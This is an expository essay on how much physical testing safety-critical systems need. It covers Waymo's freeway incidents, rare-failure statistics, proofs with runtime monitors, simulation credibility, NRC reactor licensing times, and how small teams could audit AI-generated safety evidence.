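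The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have had problems. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused all freeway rides in May 2026 because cars had driven into construction zones, recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

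California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes Waymo's statement that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

The ban doesn't contradict the crash figures. The figures come from a comparison made on city streets, so freeways are outside what NASA calls its domain of validation. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it doesn't record a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone. A large number of miles can also include very few examples of each unusual situation. Even on city streets, Waymo had to recall cars for passing stopped school buses and pause service in two states because cars drove into flooded streets.

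Waymo's software fix after the incidents in May evidently didn't cover the closures in November. AI can write such a fix quickly, but the company needs to test it in more construction zones, real or staged, to learn whether it works.

### The number of tests for rare failures

How much testing a rare failure requires follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen n successes and no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if that chance is at most 5%:

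(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4.7/p.

The formal proof for the braking car needs a minimum deceleration that the brakes can guarantee, which takes far more stops to establish than an average. If deceleration in wet stops varies by about 0.3 m/s² around its average, nine stops give that average with a standard error of 0.1 m/s². To show that fewer than one wet stop in 1,000 falls below 4 m/s², a crew needs about 3,000 stops with none below that value. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours on the track. The stops must also be independent and represent real use, so 3,000 stops on one rainy day with one set of tires would not be enough. Fitting a statistical curve to fewer stops would shorten the work, but it would require assuming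 how often the rare, weak stops occur, which is what the test is meant to measure.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test.

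| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

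For the second row, researchers have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect, which is why Waymo's much lower injury rate is already clear.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in the table. That is more than enough to assess injuries but only the bare minimum for deaths, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that nobody could drive that far before release. Waymo drove most of its miles after release, in a paid service that expanded city by city, so much of the safety evidence came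 from the public use it was supposed to justify.

These figures assume that nothing is known about the car except the miles it has driven. Evidence from before the test can lower them. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that people's confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how confident they were before it.

Faster programming can make the problem worse because, strictly speaking, the miles count only for the software version that drove them. A team that releases a new version every week would have to argue each time that the changes leave the old evidence valid.

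Aircraft have stricter limits than cars. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, 3/p is three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years, or 10,000 machines running at once 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a limit ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, before it failed. They added that budgets rarely allow tests of more than ten copies of such a system.

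They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and predict the final reliability from the rate of improvement. For the six programs they considered, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. AI can find many bugs sooner by reading the code, but this doesn't speed up the collection of statistical evidence about the bugs that remain.

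The other shortcut is to run the software faster than real time. For a system that receives one input a day, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so a single computer would save little time. Today, a data center could run the software on a million processors and complete three billion hours of testing in 125 days. But the inputs would come from a simulated flight, so the test would be only as realistic as the simulation.

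## Whether proofs, simulations and live monitoring can replace physical tests

The rule of 3/p trials assumes that engineers know only a machine's test record. Sometimes they also have a proof that a particular failure can't happen. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, a modest number of successful trials supports a much stronger claim than it would alone. Proofs that are easy to produce could then shorten the 60 days of tests and review in the 100-day project.

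The software reliability paper *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls a system "possibly perfect" if it is so simple and well analyzed that it may never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that it never will, so Littlewood and Rushby work with the probability that it won't.

### How a proof reduces the number of trials

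Let θ be the probability, before any trials, that the failure cannot occur because the proof is sound and its assumptions hold. With probability 1 − θ something is wrong, and each trial then fails with an unknown probability q. A flawed system survives n independent trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, while a perfect one always survives. By Bayes' rule, the expected probability that the next trial fails after n successes is

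(1 − θ) q (1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ)

The numerator is the chance that the system is flawed, survives n trials and then fails. The denominator is the total chance of surviving n trials, which is at least θ. The whole expression is therefore at most

((1 − θ)/θ) × q(1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody knows q, so we take the worst case. The term q(1 − q)ⁿ is zero at q = 0 and at q = 1, and setting its derivative to zero shows that it peaks at q = 1/(n + 1). Its value there is

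(1/n) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹

The second factor is always below 1/e, where e is about 2.718. So after n trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is at most

(1 − θ) / (θ·e·n)

The bound also holds if q has a range of possible values, because the average of q(1 − q)ⁿ can't exceed its maximum. The flaw that adds the most risk is one that causes a failure about once in n trials, because a flaw that failed much more often would probably have shown up in the trials, and one that fails very rarely adds little risk. Bishop and Bloomfield had earlier found the same factor for ordinary faulty software. In their result, a program that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t) after time t in use.

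To reach an expected failure rate of one in a million, a team needs about 41,000 trials if θ is 0.9 and about 3,700 if θ is 0.99. Under the 3/p rule, the team needs three million trials, but to meet a different criterion, 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

The worst-case reasoning spares engineers from guessing how bad a flawed system would be. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that experts in critical software rarely get to compare such guesses with the outcome, whereas weather forecasters do so every day. Even a guess that looks pessimistic can be too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the example of an assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This assessor needs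 4,602 successes to be 99% sure that the next 46 runs will succeed. The number rises to almost 47,000 under the worst distribution that assigns the same probabilities as the assessor's to three broad ranges.

A single failure invalidates the argument, because it shows that the system was not perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because when a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service and look for the cause. The repaired version is a new product and needs a new estimate of θ. AI may write the repair and prove it correct within an hour, but the assessors would have to explain why they should trust the new proof more than the proof of the version that failed.

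### Confidence in the assumptions is the ceiling

A proof rules out the failure only if its assumptions hold, so θ is the probability that the assumptions hold times the probability that the proof is sound if they do. θ therefore can't be larger than either probability. The percentages in this table are invented, and the numbers of trials are calculated with the formula.

| Confidence in the assumptions | Confidence in the proof | θ | Trials for one in a million |
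|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 450,000 |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 62,000 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 41,000 |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 3,700 |

Replacing a doubtful argument with a machine-checked proof cuts the number of trials needed from 450,000 to 41,000. After that, only more confidence in the proof's assumptions can reduce the number further. Proofs that are easier to produce can therefore save most of the testing when engineers mainly doubted the software, but hardly any if their main doubt was about the brakes.

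Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make a similar point about ambitious safety claims. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a new aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and that the chance is no worse than one in a thousand if they are wrong. The expected risk is at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

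Almost all of this total comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so proving a figure of one in a trillion with the same 99% confidence would leave the total at 10⁻⁵.

Engineers can become more confident in an assumption by testing it more, for example with thousands of stops on wet roads, or by weakening it. They may be only 90% sure that the brakes always supply a deceleration of at least 6 m/s², but 99% sure that they always supply at least 3 m/s². Under the weaker assumption, the braking condition limits the car to √(2 × 3 × 80), or about 21.9 m/s, when it can see 80 m ahead. Trips take longer, but the manufacturer needs fewer tests. The existing proof already covers this case because it treats the braking deceleration b as a symbol.

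As with the 3,000 wet stops, the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can change the result a lot. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a way to apply evidence from one set of conditions to another, such as from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. The assessor has to state how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, and can base that confidence partly on how often risky situations occur in each.

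### Starting with a small fleet

For aircraft, even a high θ is not enough to meet the target through flight tests alone. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, estimate that an aircraft type makes about 1,000 test flights before certification. With θ = 0.9, that gives a bound of about four failures per 100,000 flights, which is too weak for a fleet the size of the Airbus A320 family, which had already made more than 62 million flights when they wrote. They argue that certification works anyway because it only has to justify the first months of service with a few aircraft. Failure-free flights in those months then justify the next months with a larger fleet.

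Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow this way. If θ is 0.9 and a regulator wants 95% confidence of no accident, past operation without accidents supports about five times as much future operation. For a fleet of constant size, one safe year justifies five more. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet reaches that limit sooner, and one safe year justifies only about 1.45 more (√6 − 1).

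Strong prior evidence would also reduce the testing that driverless cars need. According to the same paper, the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would fall to 69 million if assessors were already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. But such confidence is hard to justify for software based on machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites the fatal failures of such cars as a reason to aim for "safe enough" instead of perfection.

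### A simple guard for a complex system

If a simpler system can stop a neural network from causing harm, engineers don't have to prove the network perfect. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing learned driving software with a conventional safety system that engineers can verify rigorously.

Littlewood and Rushby show how to estimate the reliability of such a pair, using the British nuclear power station Sizewell B as an example. Either of its two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was claimed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, not to be free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. If p is the probability that the main system fails on a demand and r is the probability that the backup is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at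 most p × r. With 99% confidence that the backup is perfect, this bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

Engineers can't normally multiply failure rates like this, because two imperfect systems tend to fail in the same difficult situations. Two rates of one in 1,000 therefore do not combine to one in a million. The multiplication is valid here because the backup either has a critical flaw or doesn't, and that does not change from one demand to the next.

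A runtime monitor applies this idea to the assumptions of a proof. With ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method for deriving monitors from verified models, the proved property holds for the real machine as long as the model allows every observed step. The procedure for the braking car is as follows.

1. The driving software, which may be a neural network, proposes to hold the speed.
2. The monitor checks the condition from the proof, v² ≤ 2b(d − x − vT), before the command takes effect.
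3. If the condition is false, a simple fallback controller brakes instead.
4. After each step, the monitor compares the measured motion with the model. With b = 6 and readings a tenth of a second apart, a braking car must have lost at least 0.6 m/s.
5. If the car has lost less, the proof no longer applies, and the car needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the broken assumption.

The monitor replaces the assumption that the brakes always supply 6 m/s² (b = 6) with the assumptions that the sensors would reveal a shortfall in time and that a safe action would still be available. These may be much easier to believe, but they are also claims about the physical world that someone has to test.

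### The Autoware controller

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) tried this on Autoware, open-source self-driving software that people use in real vehicles. Its planner lays out a path as a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller picks a waypoint ahead and computes the steering and acceleration to reach it, by default every 0.03 seconds.

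Ishii's first model followed the software closely, but its trigonometric functions made proofs in KeYmaera X difficult, so Ishii adapted a simpler model of a ground robot by Bohrer and colleagues. The adapted model describes the waypoint's position relative to the car and allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits, so it covers Autoware's exact formulas whenever they stay within those limits.

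The safety proof shows that the car stays inside a narrow band around the arc that leads to the waypoint, and that its speed is in the permitted range whenever it is very close to the waypoint. Another proof shows that some sequence of accelerations takes the car to the waypoint, but it doesn't show that Autoware chooses that sequence.

Ishii then modified Autoware to record the quantities in the proof's conditions and had it attempt 163 drives on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in each of two simulators. One uses a simple model of a car, and the other, AWSIM, uses a physics engine. A script cut the recordings into overlapping windows, each ending when the car reached the waypoint it was aiming for at the start of the window. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

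| What happened in the window | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| The starting conditions were false | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions held and the car reached its target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held but the car missed its target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A condition failed but the car reached its target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed and the car missed its target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

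The car reached its target in every window where all the conditions held, roughly 2,200 in the simple simulator and 1,500 in AWSIM. The proofs alone did not guarantee this, so the result is evidence about Autoware as well as about the model. But even 2,200 independent successes could rule out only failure rates above about one in 700, and these windows overlap, which makes the evidence weaker.

The alarms were also informative. When a window started correctly and then violated a condition, the car missed its target in 84% of cases in the simple simulator and 90% in AWSIM. But a monitor is useful only if it gives the alarm early enough, and Ishii classified whole windows after the drives without measuring how much warning the car would have had. In 16% to 23% of all windows, the proof did not apply because the conditions were false at the start or failed later, and a car on the road would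 need a safe fallback each time.

The study did not test a fallback, a real car or the avoidance of other vehicles. It does not yet replace any track test, but engineers can use its results to decide where to start. Drives in the AWSIM simulator tended to fail on bends with a radius of less than 5 m, for reasons Ishii could not determine. AI could now speed up much of the work behind such a study. Ishii had to redo the proofs from scratch because newer versions of KeYmaera X lack some of the original proof commands. Kabra and colleagues' agent completed this kind of task in under an hour.

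### Sensor error, late alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor knows only what its sensors report. Suppose that the car's speed readings are accurate to within 0.1 m/s, so the difference between two readings may be off by 0.2 m/s. On the wet road, the car loses 0.45 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of the required 0.6. The shortfall is smaller than the possible error, so the monitor can't tell the wet road from a dry one. To be certain of detecting it without false alarms, the monitor has to wait until

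4.5t + 0.2 < 6t − 0.2

which takes about 0.27 seconds. The car covers 8 m in that time, more than the 5 m it had to spare on a dry road. A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but would also brake for no reason on dry roads.

Even an instant alarm would come too late for this car, which is already braking fully. The monitor has to detect the wet road before the obstacle appears, perhaps from wheel slip at an earlier junction, so that the car can already be going slower. Stopping also isn't always possible or safe. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and a car that brakes suddenly in front of a truck may cause an accident.

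Faulty sensor data can also cause the main system and its monitor to fail together. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software did a poor job of filtering false spikes from measurements of the angle between the wing and the airflow. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no independent backup, and that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even where everything else is duplicated. Even a perfect proof that the flight controller responds correctly to its inputs would not have helped, because the inputs were wrong.

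For these reasons, engineers have to measure how well a monitor works in the vehicle that uses it. Bishop and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle, so adding a monitor does not reduce the amount of driving needed to demonstrate safety statistically. Their argument seems right for a monitor that depends on machine learning to recognize pedestrians, but less convincing for one as simple as the Sizewell backup, which engineers can seriously claim is perfect.

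Measuring how well a monitor works is harder than counting crashes, because a monitor can make two kinds of error with very different consequences. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In their example, the monitor makes two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only that there were four errors, the assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even trying to use such a log cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

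If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it is also unclear whether braking was necessary. To find out, researchers simulate what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers would have reacted. Even evaluating the monitor on real roads therefore depends partly on simulation.

### When a simulation can stand in for a test

Aviation has rules for replacing tests with calculations, a practice called certification by analysis. For example, section 25.562 of the US airworthiness standards requires each type of airliner seat to withstand two crash conditions with a dummy in it, including a forward impact with a peak deceleration of at least 16 g. A manufacturer may submit an analysis instead of new tests if it is based on crash tests of a similar seat. In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration accepts computer models for choosing the most critical version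 of a seat to test and for approving changes to a seat that has already passed.

A model can reduce physical testing by letting the same crash tests cover many designs. If a manufacturer offers 20 versions of a seat, testing them all under two conditions takes 40 crashes. Testing only the original and the two most critical versions takes six, provided that a model that reproduces those results covers the rest. The original still needs both tests, but most later versions need none. The share of a project that goes into physical validation therefore depends on how closely the new design resembles one already tested.

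Whether a new design is similar enough to a tested one depends on the physics. A slightly longer armrest changes the loads a little, and the old tests show how the frame responds to such loads. But a carbon fiber frame may crack where an aluminum one would bend, and a model tuned to frames that bend hasn't been checked against cracking. For the strength of the whole aircraft, US standards likewise let manufacturers rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. AI can run and compare thousands of these analyses, but the experience has to come from structures that people have loaded, flown or broken.

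For driverless cars, simulated driving can raise confidence in the car's safety (θ), but not above the confidence that the simulation is realistic in the respects that matter. Bishop and colleagues (2022) imagine a developer with evidence from simulators, laboratory tests and closed tracks that a car has at most one accident per 100 million km. Because the simulations may be unrealistic, the developer is only 80% confident in this figure, which is enough for a cautious start. If the aim is 90% confidence of no accident, one month with a single test car supports three more car-months of operation. A billion more simulated kilometers would not change this result unless they also gave reason to trust the simulator more.

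A simulator's realism can substantially affect the results. Ishii tested the same software on the same planned drives in two simulators. With a tolerance of 5 cm instead of 20 cm, all conditions held and the car reached its target in 64% of windows in the simple simulator, but in only 44% in the more realistic one, AWSIM. Recording the same quantities on a few real drives would show which simulator is closer to reality, and whether even 20 cm is a realistic tolerance for a car on a street.

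## Expert review and official approval

A manufacturer can argue that a proof or simulation makes some tests unnecessary, but for an aircraft, a medical device or a nuclear reactor, a regulator decides whether to accept the argument. Its reviewers check whether the evidence fits the intended use. For the braking car, this might take an afternoon with the test log. But whether one failure in a million wet stops is acceptable depends on how much risk other road users should bear. AI can help compare the evidence with the intended use and estimate the risk, but an official has to decide whether to accept that risk and answer for the decision.

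### What a proof earns under current rules

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, is meant to help decision makers judge how far they can trust a model. Under the original 2008 version, engineers rated each model from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation and the quality of the input data. A proof could raise the verification rating but not the validation rating, where the top level required results that agree with real-world data.

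For medical devices, ASME's 2018 V&V 40 standard ties the amount of evidence needed to the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If engineers use a heart valve simulation only to choose which size to put through a fatigue test, modest evidence is enough, because the test would expose a mistake. A simulation that replaces the fatigue test needs much stronger evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on simulation takes a similar approach and lists eight kinds of evidence, including code verification, bench tests and data from animals or patients. A formal proof would count mainly as code verification, so a manufacturer would normally still have to compare a high-risk model with physical measurements.

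Aviation regulators give proofs the most credit. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets manufacturers use formal proof in place of some software reviews and tests. Manufacturers must show that the method never reports a false property as true, and justify every assumption. Airbus has used proofs instead of tests of individual functions in some of the A380's software. But a proof about source code doesn't cover the computer that runs it, so manufacturers still have to test the finished program on the type of computer used in the aircraft. DO-333 applies only to software and doesn't reduce flight testing.

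### Two years for a construction permit

Approval times for nuclear reactors are documented in unusual detail. TerraPower, an American reactor developer, applied in March 2024 for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the permit in March 2026.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to accept the application for review | Not in the schedule | About 2 months |
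| Technical review | 27 months | 18 months |
| Commission's review and hearing | Not in the schedule | About 3 months |

Reading and analysis take a lot of labor. NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024) estimated that the review would take 27,000 staff hours and $4 million for contractors, excluding the hearing. The review finished 11% under budget. If staff hours were also 11% below the estimate, the staff spent about 24,000 hours, or nine people working full time for 18 months.

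The NRC based the schedule partly on the availability of its staff, who were reviewing 13 related technical reports at the same time. An application can therefore wait in a queue even when each document takes little time to read.

Requests for more evidence add to the wait. TerraPower's subsidiary promised to answer each request within 30 days, or 45 days in a second round. The full exchange takes longer because each request passes through several layers of management before it reaches the applicant. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical cycle takes 60 to 90 days. Six cycles in a row would take 12 to 18 months, even if an AI wrote every answer in a minute.

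The law also requires the NRC to hold a hearing on a construction permit, even if nobody objects. For Hermes, a small test reactor, the NRC expected the hearing to take about 1,500 staff hours. The NRC gives March 4, 2026 as the date of the Kemmerer hearing and March 9 as the date of the permit decision.

The permit doesn't allow TerraPower to run the reactor. According to Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026), the NRC stressed that it had not approved the design. TerraPower expects to finish construction in February 2031. It must submit a safety report on the plant as built, and the NRC must find that the plant can operate safely. Improving the first review can't supply that evidence because the plant doesn't exist yet.

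### Faster drafts

Applicants have already used AI to write documents much faster. In a test described by the Department of Energy (2026), an AI tool converted a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into parts of an NRC license application. It produced 208 pages in one day, not counting the time an expert then spent checking the result. A team normally takes four to six weeks, or 20 to 30 working days. The tool also listed information that a real application would need but the source documents lacked.

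Experts had already written the safety analyses that the AI used in the test, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*. The AI therefore saved time in rewriting evidence, not in producing it. In another trial, AI wrote a chapter of a safety analysis from a database of engineering information. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) reports that experts judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft.

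### Faster decisions

The NRC's decisions have also become faster, but AI probably explains little of the improvement up to the end of 2025. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists six completed reviews.

| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 1 test reactor | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Hermes 2 test reactors | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% |
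| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| Kemmerer Unit 1 | 27 | 18 | 11% |

Hermes 2 saved the largest share of resources, partly because the NRC could reuse environmental information from Hermes 1. For Kemmerer, the NRC had already cut its target from 27 months to 19 by July 2025. The NRC's internal chatbot started the next month, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), and most of the agency's AI projects were still pilots in March 2026.

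AI may have helped more since then. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews. In September, the NRC permitted construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee (*First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, World Nuclear News, 2026). The review took 14 months instead of the planned 17, according to the NRC (2026). But the site already had an early permit, and the reviewers could draw on work by their Canadian counterparts. An official's statement isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from these advantages or from the new deadlines.

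### Where AI-assisted reviews would still wait

Dave and colleagues modeled how much AI could shorten a large review, using 1,236 NRC documents and the earlier NuScale review, in which the regulator asked more than 4,000 questions. They estimate that a conventional review takes 42 months. In their model, this falls to 21 months if the applicant and the regulator each use AI internally but still exchange formal letters, and to 15 months if their AI agents also exchange routine questions directly through a shared, logged channel.

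In this model, about 290 novel questions determine how long the work takes. Most can proceed in parallel, but 39 depend on earlier answers, in chains of six. The breakdown of the model's time below uses the paper's values.

| Where the time goes | AI inside each organization | AI agents also exchange questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | 105 days | 105 days |
| Human review, including the queue | 126 days | 126 days |
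| Passing questions and answers between organizations | 210 days | 35 days |
| Fixed period before the application | 180 days | 180 days |
| Total | 621 days | 446 days |

Drafting doesn't appear in the table because speeding it up would save no time. The AI needs only six hours per novel answer and works while the 15-day physics calculation runs. Doubling the number of human reviewers would save 42 days, and faster simulation would also help.

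These are projections, and several of the inputs are guesses. The model includes no hearing and no new physical tests. A design change can also restart part of a review, as happened when NuScale redesigned the valves of its emergency cooling system. The NRC has since completed construction permit reviews in 14 and 18 months without the proposed channel, but these permits require less detail than the design certification in the model.

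Dave and colleagues also staged a mock review of software that monitors a sodium system. The regulator's AI agent got answers to two rounds of simple questions in less than two minutes. In a second exchange, it requested validation test results and found that the formal test reports were incomplete and that nobody had reviewed them independently. The agent drafted a formal request, and the demonstration ended there because engineers would have to do the missing work. AI found the gap much sooner than a conventional exchange of letters would have.

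### Delay as a policy choice

Much of the waiting comes from rules and habits that institutions can change without AI. Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, found that reviews by lawyers, managers and an independent advisory committee, which the NRC used to do one after another, had at times taken about a third of the schedule. The first plan for Kemmerer allowed nine months between the nearly final safety evaluation and the final one. The revised plan ran the reviews in parallel and allowed four months, and the plan for Clinch River allowed one month.

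Hearings have also become shorter. Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory analysis that found mandatory hearings typically delayed a license by about six months and added little. The hearing for Hermes 1 took about four months. For Hermes 2, the commission worked mainly from written documents and took ten weeks.

Contested hearings on an application can take a year or more. In October 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that limits them to six, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The hearings will also start during the staff's technical review. The agency's general counsel expects them to finish no later than that review, in which case they would no longer add to the total approval time.

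A May 2025 presidential order set 18-month deadlines for decisions on new reactors. Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) notes that caps on the fees the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can recover enforce these deadlines. Policy can also reduce the need for new physical evidence. Under another rule of October 2026, companies can reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactor projects in their applications, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

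There is a strong case that policy caused much of the delay. At Kemmerer, the largest planned time saving came from changing the order of the work. The schedules don't show whether reviewers still find as many faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others objected to the rule on reusing data, and some commenters feared that it would weaken independent review. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate every project itself. But it is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were the most experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them. If experienced judgement is the scarce resource, shorter deadlines with fewer experts could save time but reduce safety, and the effects might not appear until a plant has run for years.

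### Tools for reviewers

Better tools could let the remaining experts review more work. For the braking proof, a tool could list the assumption b = 6 and show reviewers a simulated car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² and hits the obstacle. Reviewers would then probably ask whether the model accounts for rain.

Ammann also wants reviewers to be able to trace who or what made each choice in a model, and why. The planned system's database would accept a theorem only if a small checker had confirmed its proof. If two agents changed a model in incompatible ways, the system would show which requirement the combined changes violate, whereas today's tools show only which lines of text differ. Ammann also hopes for certificates that a regulator can check without seeing a company's secrets.

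Engineers wanted traceable evidence long before AI agents came into use. Hoffman, Orient and colleagues (2019) describe software at Sandia that records every step of a simulation study, from input parameters to results, so that colleagues and customers can review it. One earlier study of weapon performance needed 2,000 simulations, each taking a day, and finished too late to make much difference. The Sandia team estimated that the new software could make similar work three times faster and more credible.

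The NRC is testing an AI assistant for its technical reviewers. According to NRC slides, the assistant compares an application with earlier ones and checks it against questions that reviewers have asked before. This should work well for a reactor that resembles earlier designs, but the most important question about a new type may be one that nobody has asked yet.

A record of sources helps only if the sources support the claims. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026), a review of how scientists use AI agents, cites a finding that roughly a quarter to a half of the citations by current AI models with web search didn't support the specific claim. Dave and colleagues would require every binding statement by an agent to cite a source, and a responsible person to sign it. A digital signature proves who approved a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true.

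### How many agents a small team can audit

Ammann hopes that a small team can audit a much larger fleet of agents. That depends on how much of the fleet's output people still have to read. If a reviewer can check ten pages an hour, the 208 pages that the Energy Department's tool wrote in a day would take about 21 hours, enough to keep nearly three reviewers busy. If trusted programs could check 95% of the content, one reviewer could keep up with seven or eight such tools. At 99%, one reviewer could keep up with almost 40.

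People reviewing a formal proof have to read only the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement. Lotz and Wenzel find that AI saves the most time where a computer can test the result against a criterion set in advance. They suggest validating each tool once, as hospitals do with laboratory analyzers, so that people have to check only which tools an AI agent used and with what inputs.

Random checks can help a small team review a large number of claims. By the 3/p rule, a reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no error can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the claims are wrong, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. But a sample of 300 from ten thousand has a 97% chance of missing any particular claim, and one wrong value for the brakes is enough to make a safety proof useless. Reviewers therefore have to read all the critical assumptions and sample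 only the rest.

Studies of human oversight give reasons to doubt that reading. Lotz and Wenzel report that records of complex agents' steps are usually too long for people to review, and that AI models' explanations don't reliably reflect how the models reached their answers. People also tend to confirm what an automated system proposes. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

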